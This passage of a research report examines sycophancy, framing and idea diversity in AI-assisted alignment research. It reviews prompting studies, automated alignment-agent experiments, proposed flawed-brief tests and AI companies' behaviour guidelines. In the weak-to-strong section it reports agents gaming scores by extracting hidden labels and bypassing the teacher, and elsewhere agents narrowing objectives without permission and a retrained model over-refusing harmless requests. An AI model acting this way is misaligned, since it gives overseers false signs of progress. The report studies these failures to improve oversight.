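In a separate comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises users to ask "Is X true?" and developers to build the restatement into their standing instructions. This takes very little effort, but the benefit may be small, since the median score was only 1 out of 15. The study found less flattery, but it did not test whether the replies stayed accurate and helpful, so it does not show that the models' objections improved.

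A question can still hint at the desired answer. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added hints such as "It is probably the case" or "It is probably not the case" to debate questions, and measured how often six models answered yes. Their score is essentially

S = log10(share of yes after a hint towards yes / share of yes after a hint towards no).

If a model answers yes 80% of the time after one hint and 40% after the other, S is 0.30. A model scores 0 if the hints don't change its answers, and below 0 if its answers shift in the opposite direction. Hints worded as commands, such as "Consider that it's certainly A", had the most consistent effect. Hints worded as questions usually had less effect.

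Telling the models not to be sycophantic was unreliable, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. A longer prompt with ten worked examples worked better. In each example, the model notes what the user suggests, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, answers from general knowledge, and only then decides. With strong hints, this prompt brought Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, meaning that it said yes more than twice as often after a hint towards yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was contrarian, scoring −0.37, which means that it said yes less than half as often after a hint towards yes. The prompt did little to cause this, since Haiku had scored −0.35 without it.

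In a further check by Bhalla and Gligorić, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence under the longer prompt. But each final answer was a single word, so the trial cannot show whether considering the opposite leads to good arguments.

A director can also withhold their own position. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts, and only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.3 units of log odds. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.9 units.

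The researchers then showed the model a verdict from a copy of itself that knew the parties only by random letters. This reduced the bias more than any instruction did, but GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A director is therefore better off reading the blinded answer directly than letting a copy that knows who the parties are revise it. The director should also do the blinding, because the models rarely chose to consult a blinded copy about these disputes, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

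In research, a director could withhold their opinion by giving a fresh session the question and the data but not the favoured hypothesis. The nearest evidence is a small test by Baig and colleagues, in which models chose better between two alignment proposals when they weren't shown the question the proposals were meant to answer. But the director's hypothesis may contain real knowledge, which the session would lose. Withholding it also leaves the question and the measure of success unchanged, so it protects against deference to an opinion more than against a poor framing.

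### One alignment question in three forms

The requests below are invented for illustration. A team has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it has caught 95% of the lies in a test set.

| Form | Request |
|---|---|
| Leading | I'm convinced that our probe detects deception, because it caught 95% of the lies in our test. Help me plan a paper showing that developers can use it to monitor deployed models. |
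| Neutral | A probe caught 95% of the lies in a test set. What does this tell a developer about monitoring deployed models, and what doesn't it tell them? |
| Best case against | Make the strongest case that this 95% result says little about monitoring deployed models. For each objection, name an observation that would show it to be wrong. |

An assistant could answer the leading request with a competent plan for more test sets and never discuss whether the probe would work in use. The neutral request allows for that discussion. The third request should produce specific objections, such as that the probe would raise too many false alarms. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, fewer than 1% of the answers it flags will be deceptive. The team can check this by measuring the false-alarm rate. Another objection could be that the test used lies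 told on instruction, which may look different inside the model from lies that serve the model's own goals.

The third request would produce objections even if the probe worked perfectly, so the number of objections doesn't show whether the probe works. The request therefore asks what would refute each one.

A reader also needs a way to tell a real challenge from a polite reservation. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) tells graders to judge a reply by which assumptions it accepts, because words like "but" and "however" are not enough to make it a challenge. By that standard, "Promising, but try more datasets" accepts the team's framing completely. Even the request for the best case against the result assumes that catching lies is the right goal. A model can also mislead people by omission, so the director might have to ask separately whether the team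 should look for something other than lies.

An experimenter could turn the illustration into a test by sending all three forms to several models and having specialists judge the objections without seeing the requests. *SyPS* (2026) already compares neutral, confident, validation-seeking and anti-sycophancy wordings in this way, but it scores agreement and uses personal situations.

### Asking for several answers

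A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same joke each time. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy for this typicality bias called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks once for five jokes and the probability of each. They argue that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most stereotyped joke, whereas the most likely reply to a request for a distribution resembles the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining. A user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied results.

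The table shows average diversity, measured with embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer per request | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, the plain list accounts for 59% to 89% of the improvement. The probabilities made more difference in human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the variety of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. The basic version of the method somewhat lowered quality, as scored by a model, mostly for smaller models. Variants that added step-by-step reasoning or several rounds avoided the loss in larger models.

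*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for all the answers in one request gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. Someone directing an assistant can therefore probably get much of the benefit by asking for a plain list without probabilities, although Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when a list was too long. Neither team tested research ideas, and the ideas in a list can still all be combinations of existing methods. The stated probabilities describe how typical an answer is, so a low one doesn't mean the idea is good or bad.

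A single list doesn't suit a laboratory that wants hundreds of ideas from separate runs. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had a model name five broad directions for a task, then divided 150 runs equally among them without showing any run another run's ideas. They compared this with methods that first generate 150 ideas, then show some of them to each run and ask for something different. The tasks were writing stories and slogans and finding uses for everyday objects. The table gives results for GPT-5.4, compared with 150 independent runs asked only for novel and appropriate responses.

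| Method | Increase in average distance between ideas | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each run to stand out from other likely responses | 0.04 | 1.1 times as many |
| Assign five directions and ask each run to stand out | 0.17 | 1.6 times |
| Show each run three earlier ideas and ask for a different one | 0.17 | 3.7 times |

Assigning directions gave the same increase for less than half the cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gave a clearly larger increase than showing earlier ideas did. Automatic quality scores also rose, but no person rated the ideas.

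However, average distance favours this method because it can be high even when the ideas within each of the five groups are nearly identical. The methods that showed earlier ideas did better on the distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour. Ibrahim and colleagues also took all five directions from the model. If the model omits a direction, none of the 150 runs will be assigned to it, so a research director should at least add directions from people who disagree.

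Another option is to mix models. Liu and colleagues asked 18 open models for 50 answers to open-ended requests. They scored each set of answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models, instead of all from the best one, raised the score from 23.8% to 25.6% on one set of requests but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. The best model varied by request. Always picking it would have raised the scores to 33.0% and 59.6%, but a trained selector achieved only a small part of that gain.

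### Creative prompts

Designers have developed many techniques to help people get past the first obvious idea. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) turned six of them into prompts for language models, including brainstorming and TRIZ, a method for solving engineering problems. Two plain prompts and four written specially for AI brought the total to 25. Five models used these prompts on 81 design problems, such as an irrigation system or a way to promote diversity in a university. The study also varied the problems by adding ordinary, unusual or surprising adjectives.

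The technique-based prompts produced more novel ideas than the plain ones, with novelty measured as distance from the plain prompts' ideas. Short instructions to go beyond obvious answers and include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions" were among the best prompts, and often beat elaborate procedures designed for people. The best prompts also produced rarer ideas, meaning ideas further from the same model's other ideas for the problem.

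The five models' ideas still stayed similar to one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology. This can happen because prompts can move every model in the same direction. If two models both replace an ordinary irrigation timer with a swarm of flying sensors, each idea is further from the usual answer, but the two ideas are no further from each other. Surprising adjectives similarly made ideas more novel but sets of ideas less diverse.

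A rarer idea may help a single researcher, but the prompts did little to widen a field's set of approaches. Carichon and colleagues used only automatic measures and did not test whether the ideas would work, so it is unknown how much the prompts reduced the ideas' quality. A loss of quality could matter a lot in research, where a wild idea takes months to test.

### Personas, opponents and debate

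A persona is a description of someone for the model to act as. The best evidence that personas can produce real variety comes from the immigration data, where Miao and colleagues' agents with opposing beliefs chose different measures and statistical models. The researchers made good use of this variety in the m-value. But each agent also reported a one-sided result with great apparent certainty, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that mentioning a persona once had little effect. A director who uses personas should therefore read all the analyses, not just the one each persona selects, and check that the personas differed in their choices and not only in their wording.

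An assigned opponent will disagree whether or not a claim is wrong, so its disagreement is not evidence against the claim. A small model in Petrov and colleagues' experiment tried to prove almost any statement on request, true or false. In the society of 936 agents, reviewers who saw only the text objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to faulty ones, so their objections were weak evidence of a fault.

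Criticism in the same project was more useful when an editor tested it by running code, and about half of the major criticisms then overturned a study's main conclusion. This is some of the only evidence from real research for any of these remedies, but it covers only objections that code can settle. Those rarely include objections to a study's research question or measure of success. Jhaveri and colleagues' instruction to "think in opposites" similarly makes the model run a test that could prove it wrong instead of just arguing.

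In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers. If all of them are copies of one model, their initial answers differ only by chance or because of the roles they were given. Suppose five copies each have an 80% chance of adopting a faulty framing, independently of one another. In 33% of debates, all five start with that framing and have no disagreement to discuss. If the copies always settle on the majority's view, the group ends up with the faulty framing 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single copy.

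Debate can do better than this only if a good argument from the minority persuades the rest. That is more plausible when someone can produce a counterexample or a failed test than when the dispute is about what is worth measuring. Agents in the 936-agent project tended to converge on an early leader when they could see one another's scores, so sharing results too soon may reduce variety. Assigning sides prevents early agreement, but someone must then judge the debate, and a judge running on the same model may share the debaters' blind spots.

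Christian and Mazor mention a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the conversation, to expose vague or deceptive answers. This could reveal whether the opponent's position depends on what it has just heard, but it addresses evasion more than errors the models share. Ibrahim and colleagues list debate among the methods that can make a set of ideas more diverse, but they did not test it, and they note that it needs extra calls and shared information. Co-Scientist's simulated debates are part of a larger system, so its successes do not show what the debates contributed. There is therefore little reason to expect a debate between copies of a model to expose a framing they all accept.

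### Training against sycophancy and for variety

Training could change a model's default behaviour, so that users would not have to repeat a prompt with every request. An early attempt, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), fine-tuned Google's PaLM models on artificial examples. The trained models repeated users' opinions less often, including users' wrong answers to simple sums. The method worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims that the model did not know to be true or false. This makes sense because a model can learn to put the facts ahead of the user's opinion only if it knows the facts. The same filter would remove open research questions, so any benefit for research would have to carry over from questions with known answers.

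Papadatos and Freedman, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, changed the reward instead. They used a probe to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and penalized them, so that training would no longer favour flattering responses. If those markers also appear when agreement is warranted, the penalty will discourage a model from accepting correct suggestions too.

The evidence that training produces contrariness is limited. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more often dismissive, which is consistent with a mild overcorrection. GPT-4.1's bias against the user came from a prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 went against strong hints on debate questions even without a special prompt, possibly because of its training, but the trial did not test the cause. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that models trained to do well on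 a sycophancy test might learn to disagree or hedge every time. Including correct suggestions in the test would reveal this.

Other methods train for variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds explicit markers to prompts, each linked to a different way of answering, and rewards the model for diversity as well as quality. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied answers on demand before reinforcement learning. In mathematics and code, this kept the model's attempts diverse during later training, which gave that training more approaches to learn from. A model prepared with standard fine-tuning narrowed towards a few kinds of solution.

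Variety is easier to reward in mathematics and code, because a checker can confirm that two different solutions are both correct. Research ideas have no such checker. If the reward came from embedding distance, a model could earn it by describing one idea in different words. If it came from a model judge, the judge's biases would limit what counted as a good alternative. It would be safer to start with research tasks that have several known solutions, where specialists can confirm that the approaches differ. Even then, learning to find different answers to a question may not help a model detect that the question is wrong.

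## Automated alignment researchers in practice

In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, agents worked for days on alignment problems and outscored human researchers. People had chosen the problems and how to score them, so the studies show how well agents search for solutions within that framing, but not whether they would question it.

### The weak-to-strong study

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model (the teacher) labels training examples for a stronger one (the student). The aim is to make the student better than the teacher. Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot responses was preferred.

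Their score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is essentially

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days would work 112 hours in a week. The agents could also invent methods, while the researchers had set out to tune known ones.

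The agents shared results and code on a forum. To stop them all pursuing the same idea, the researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data or using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. These agents kept exploring different methods. A second team of nine agents received no directions and soon converged on a few methods, such as self-training. That team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human score.

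Human input therefore seems to have made the research more varied. But there was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. The measure of variety was the entropy over Claude's eleven families of method. Agents with different instructions will start in different families, so the more informative finding is that they stayed in different ones.

In early trials, the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, and much worse when Claude wrote a list of specific ideas for them in advance. Many of Claude's ideas were again about self-training, which suggests that a laboratory can't rely on the model to supply the missing variety.

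### Surprises and exploits

The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which the researchers called "alien", kept a training example only if it met several criteria, including that the teacher's label fitted how the student already grouped similar examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75. These successes show that agents can prove researchers wrong about which methods will work, although they do not tally their predictions.

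The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They could also extract hidden labels by changing a single answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits, but they detected and disqualified them. A director would want to know that the score could rise without progress on the problem, but these agents used that flaw to score higher.

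Some of the legitimate success was also specific to the original data. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and another top method made the student worse than its teacher on coding. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, so a better trial might succeed.

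The agents could drop any hypothesis or method, but not the score, the data or the two models. If an agent had concluded that a small language model is a poor stand-in for a human supervisor, it could have posted this on the forum, but the post would not have raised its PGR. Wen and colleagues tracked the agents' scores and the variety and complexity of their ideas, but did not count such objections.

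### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar approach to ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

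The researchers scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so agents could not neglect a difficult benchmark. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

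According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to larger models and to Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test or revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed the check on general abilities or scored zero, and a trial run might have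 revealed some of those problems. The result shows that repeated testing beats a single untested proposal, but not that agents have better ideas than experienced researchers.

The researchers also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these scored similarly to 30 runs that chose their own direction. In a test on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), they also compared teams whose agents each had a different human idea, teams whose agents all had the same one, and teams with none. The results conflict with those of the weak-to-strong study.

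| | Weak-to-strong study | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Human guidance | Vague directions | Full written methods |
| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 |
| Extra variety from different starting points | Lasted | Gone within about 20 attempts |
| Effect on the score | Faster progress and a higher final score | No improvement |

In the jailbreak test, teams with five different ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 methods. The jailbreak result is based on more teams, so it casts doubt on how reliably human directions preserve variety. But the agents also had different instructions, which required them to try the human idea faithfully and then let them abandon it if another mechanism clearly worked better. Giving agents permission to reject a director's method may have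 made their research less varied, because they all moved to the same alternative.

That alternative usually came from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had proposed. This is homogenization, not deference to a director, and it did little visible harm to the scores. When Chen and colleagues allowed only methods that a model judge rated surprising, the scores were as high or higher. On Petri, the resulting method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

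### What the choice of benchmark decided

An experiment within the August study shows how much depended on the human framing. One team was given a single benchmark to improve on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not seen, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had much the same problem. A poor choice of measure can thus waste most of a capable team's work. In the main experiment, humans avoided this by choosing several benchmarks.

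People also anticipated that a model can look safer by refusing more requests. When agents retrained a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten failures at once, their highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 but failed the researchers' checks because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best attempt that passed the checks scored 21.6.

Each agent's briefing defined the failure, named the benchmarks and suggested what would improve each score. The agents could reject a researcher's method, but they could not change the definition or the benchmarks. The researchers did not measure whether any agent objected to either. They had a monitor read all 1,601 transcripts for cheating, which it found in 39. Researchers could search the transcripts in the same way to count how often agents doubted a benchmark or a definition. The single-benchmark teams would be the best place to start, because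 their measure of success had a known flaw.

### Newer runs with less fixed goals

Agents have more control over the framing when their task is to create the measure of success. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents. It revised each benchmark over ten rounds, using test scores and criticism from a model judge. Depending on the condition, a person gave the agent no direction, a one-sentence aim, or a detailed specification with source material. The team then tested the best version of each benchmark on Claude Opus 5, which had not been used to develop it. A lower score means a harder benchmark, which leaves more room to measure progress.

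| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms | One sentence | 83.1 |
| | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| | Detailed | 84.4 |

The benchmark the agent designed on its own was almost useless for telling strong models apart, and detailed direction helped more than a brief aim. However, Li and colleagues made only one run without direction, and its subject differed from those of the other benchmarks. A hard benchmark can also measure the wrong thing, so the judge checked validity as well. The contrast with the August study still makes sense, because Chen's agents already had good measures and needed methods, whereas Li's agent had to decide what was worth measuring.

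Studies of open-ended research also suggest that agents seldom reconsider their whole approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they regularly made small changes to a failing approach but did not start over. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, reports that agents often recognised a problem, such as a broken baseline, but carried on without fixing it.

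Agents sometimes depart from a brief. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined the records of 64 attempts at open scientific problems and found that agents repeatedly ran fewer experiments or narrowed the objective without permission. These changes make the task easier without criticizing it, so they give the director no reason to think that the original question was wrong.

There seems to be no comparable study of conceptual questions in alignment, such as what would count as evidence that a model has goals of its own. Agents might challenge framings more often on such questions, because they earn no score for accepting one, or less often, because no experiment would contradict the framing.

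### A test with flawed briefs

An experimenter could measure whether agents question a framing by giving them research briefs with known flaws and counting how often they point the flaws out. Two existing tests are similar to this, and they had opposite results. *PseudoBench* (2026) told seven agents to write research papers supporting 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. The agents almost never refused outright. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave five agents a brief for a physics simulation, with a false claim in it about the timing of light from two kinds of particle. All five found that their data contradicted the claim and said so.

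The difference probably lies in the instructions. *PseudoBench* asked for support, so an agent that complied was following instructions, while Eulig's agents had to calculate the quantity that the false claim described. Neither test put the flaw in the measure of success. When the flaw is there, an agent can do everything the brief asks without encountering a contradiction.

The test also needs sound briefs, because an agent that objects to everything would catch every flaw. *SoundnessBench* shows how misleading a test without sound briefs could be. The table gives averages for its 12 models, using conference reviewers' scores as the standard.

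| Prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 8.2% | 17.8 points |
| Stricter | 80.1% | 63.8% | 16.3 points |

Under the stricter prompt, the models rejected weak proposals three times as often but became no better at telling them from sound ones. Each flawed brief should therefore have a sound counterpart that differs in one detail. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) already pairs tasks this way to test whether agents notice that a task is impossible or ambiguous. The briefs below are invented examples for alignment research.

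| Part of the framing | Sound brief | Flawed twin |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Find which of two training methods reduces lying more, using a model that lies in 40% of test cases | Use a model that never lies in the test |
| Concept | Reduce hallucination, defined as claims that the source does not support | Define it as claims that the source does not state word for word |
| Assumption | Estimate misbehaviour in ordinary use from tests that resemble ordinary use | Use tests that announce themselves as tests |
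| Measure of success | Reduce sycophancy, scored on questions where the user is right half the time | Score it on questions where the user is always wrong |

An agent could complete any of the flawed briefs and report an apparently successful result. With the last one, for example, it could train a model to contradict every user. Specialists would read each agent's messages and report, then record whether the agent followed the brief without comment, changed the task without saying so, mentioned the flaw only at the end, or said early that the brief should change. An objection would count only if it identified the planted flaw, since a general call for caution fits any brief. The main result would be the share of flawed briefs an agent challenged correctly, minus the share of sound ones it wrongly called flawed.

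In some runs, the brief could add that the director has relied on the approach for years. If agents then objected less often, that would show they were deferring to the director. In other runs, the brief could invite objections. If agents then found many more flaws, that would show they can see the flaws but are unwilling to volunteer them, and a standing invitation to object would be an easy remedy. Human researchers should receive the same briefs as a baseline.

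With 100 pairs of briefs, a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid to run an agent, 200 five-hour runs would cost about $4,000, plus the computing for experiments.

The designers can plant only flaws that they recognise, and a capable agent may spot those easily. A harder test could use benchmarks whose faults were discovered after the agent's training cutoff, since competent researchers had relied on those benchmarks without noticing the faults. Even that test would not include the errors that the whole field still makes.

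## Following instructions and disagreeing with the people who give them

An agent that notices a flaw in its brief can carry on without mentioning it, quietly change the task, refuse, or do the work and report the flaw. The last option involves deference in action, which means doing the assigned work, without deference in belief, which means telling the director what the director already thinks. For example, a structural engineer who thinks a client has chosen the wrong site can still draw the plans and warn in the covering letter that the ground is unstable.

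If AI agents could work this way, developers would not have to choose between agents that people control and agents that tell people they are wrong. Some agents in *Into the Unknown* did nearly the opposite when they narrowed their objectives without permission.

### When the task is to choose what to study

The two kinds of deference are easy to separate when the task is narrow, such as measuring how often a lie detector raises false alarms. The agent takes the measurement and adds that false alarms are not the main problem. Separating them is harder when the agent has to select evidence, because the selection affects what people later believe.

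Suppose a director tells an agent to run only experiments that are likely to support a hypothesis, and the agent reports every result accurately. In the two-rule example of selective evidence, the assistant's genuine examples misled only users who didn't know how it had chosen them. An honest report therefore has to include the results, which experiments the agent considered, and why it ran the ones it did.

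Disclosure prevents false confidence, but it can't supply the missing evidence. In the same example, informed users stay at even odds about which rule is true. Similarly, suppose a doctor in Zollman's model must always prescribe the old drug and hears from nobody who prescribes the new one. The doctor might honestly say that the new drug has a 40% chance of being better, and would still give that answer after a thousand rounds. Obeying instructions about what to study thus limits what an agent can later have an informed opinion about.

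A director may also leave the choice entirely to the agent, for example by asking for the ten most promising projects. The list is then a statement of the agent's opinion, so an agent that fills it with the director's favourites defers in belief as well as in action. It could instead return two lists, one using the director's criteria and one using its own, and explain the differences. But a large project involves thousands of smaller choices, such as which prompts to test and which runs to discard, and nobody would read two versions of each. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, choices of this size were enough to produce opposite conclusions about immigration.

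### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar purpose. Anthropic describes it as explaining the values the company would like Claude to have, and why. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. The two documents are fairly close on the points that matter to a research director.

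| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about | Don't sincerely assert what Claude believes to be false; arguing an assigned side is allowed |
| Objections | Point out what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user | Voice concerns while complying, or openly decline |
| Unrequested advice | Raise relevant considerations, but don't lecture | Volunteer useful information, though this duty is weaker than the duty not to deceive |
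| Human oversight | Accept correction and shutdown; raise disagreements through proper channels | Don't undermine legitimate oversight; express disagreement in ways the overseers would accept |

To limit sycophancy, OpenAI's Model Spec tells GPT to approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't assume they want one because of what it thinks they would like to hear. The Spec also covers memories of earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. This may be hard to achieve with current models, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile increased inappropriate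 agreement.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) gives an example of how OpenAI wants GPT to balance a user's past and present wishes. A user who once asked GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, since simply ordering the cake or flatly refusing would break the rules. By analogy, if a director asks an agent at the start of a project to speak up whenever the evidence looks weak, the agent should do so even when a later request leaves no obvious room for it.

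The Spec ranks oversight above these defaults, and no instruction in a conversation can override it. GPT must accept correction from people with legitimate authority even when it is confident they are wrong, because its confidence may be mistaken. It must not hide or falsify relevant information, and the rule also covers human control over future models.

Claude's constitution allows it to refuse some requests. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes its guidance that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". So it should not deliberately write a weak proposal for a project it dislikes and present it as its best work.

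Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always follow the constitution.

### A director who wants support for a doubtful programme

Suppose a director has spent five years developing a questionnaire that asks models about their own honesty, and the programme's funding is up for renewal. An agent finds 12 studies that compared the questionnaire's scores with models' behaviour. The scores predicted behaviour in four of the studies but not in the other eight. What the agent should do depends on the request.

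If the director calls the programme promising and asks for a summary of the evidence, both documents imply that the agent should still report all 12 studies and say that most of them count against the questionnaire, since the director has not asked for a one-sided summary.

If the director asks for the strongest case for renewal, both documents allow the agent to write it. The Spec lets users request a perspective, and the constitution treats such writing as a performative assertion, a category that includes playing devil's advocate, as Mowshowitz explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. However, the funder may read the application as a fair account of the evidence. Under the Spec, GPT should consider people who will rely on its work and follow professional norms, and scientific norms would usually require the application to mention the eight contrary studies. GPT should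 therefore tell the director about them and recommend including them. Claude could do the same, or decline to write a version that leaves them out. The director would learn little from a refusal without reasons, so a laboratory that uses Claude should ask for them.

The director might instead ask the agent to choose next year's experiments to strengthen the case. The agent could repeat the conditions of the four successful studies, report the results truthfully, and still leave everyone with too much confidence in the questionnaire. The rules on overlooked consequences and useful information suggest that it should warn the director of this and propose an experiment whose results could go against the programme. How firmly to press the point is a matter of judgment. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what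 OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

The stakes are higher if a developer plans to use the questionnaire to decide whether a new model is safe to release. The eight contrary studies would then be relevant to human control over a future model. On a plausible reading of the Spec's oversight rule, GPT would have to disclose them to the people responsible for the release, whatever the director wanted.

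*PseudoBench* and the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues showed that actual agents often fall short of this. Better compliance with the rules on sharing doubts would not fully solve the problem, because an agent that learned the director's framing from the same literature as the director may have no doubts to share.

### How honest agents could produce a misleading safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They note that many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define exactly what a bus is. They argue that the dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

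Three such tasks are central to alignment, and all three involve framing. Researchers can't safely test a very capable system in settings where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and smaller models, and judge what the results imply for the real system. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistakes. Finally, they have to decide which research directions are worth pursuing and whether the programme as a whole is broad enough.

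Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. It also makes it harder to separate acting on people's instructions from adopting their beliefs, because gaining their approval becomes part of the task. An agent would get a lower reward for raising a sound objection that reviewers think is wrong than for leaving it out.

Human scientists also write for reviewers, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to think that agents' errors would be harder to catch. One is that agents make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and people may be unable to understand some of their later arguments. Eventually, agents would also propose the measures of success, and a subtle flaw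 in a measure would affect every study that used it.

Finally, someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of how likely the new system is to be dangerous. The formula for correlated estimates shows how shared errors reduce the value of extra studies, but it only uses correlations between pairs of studies. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

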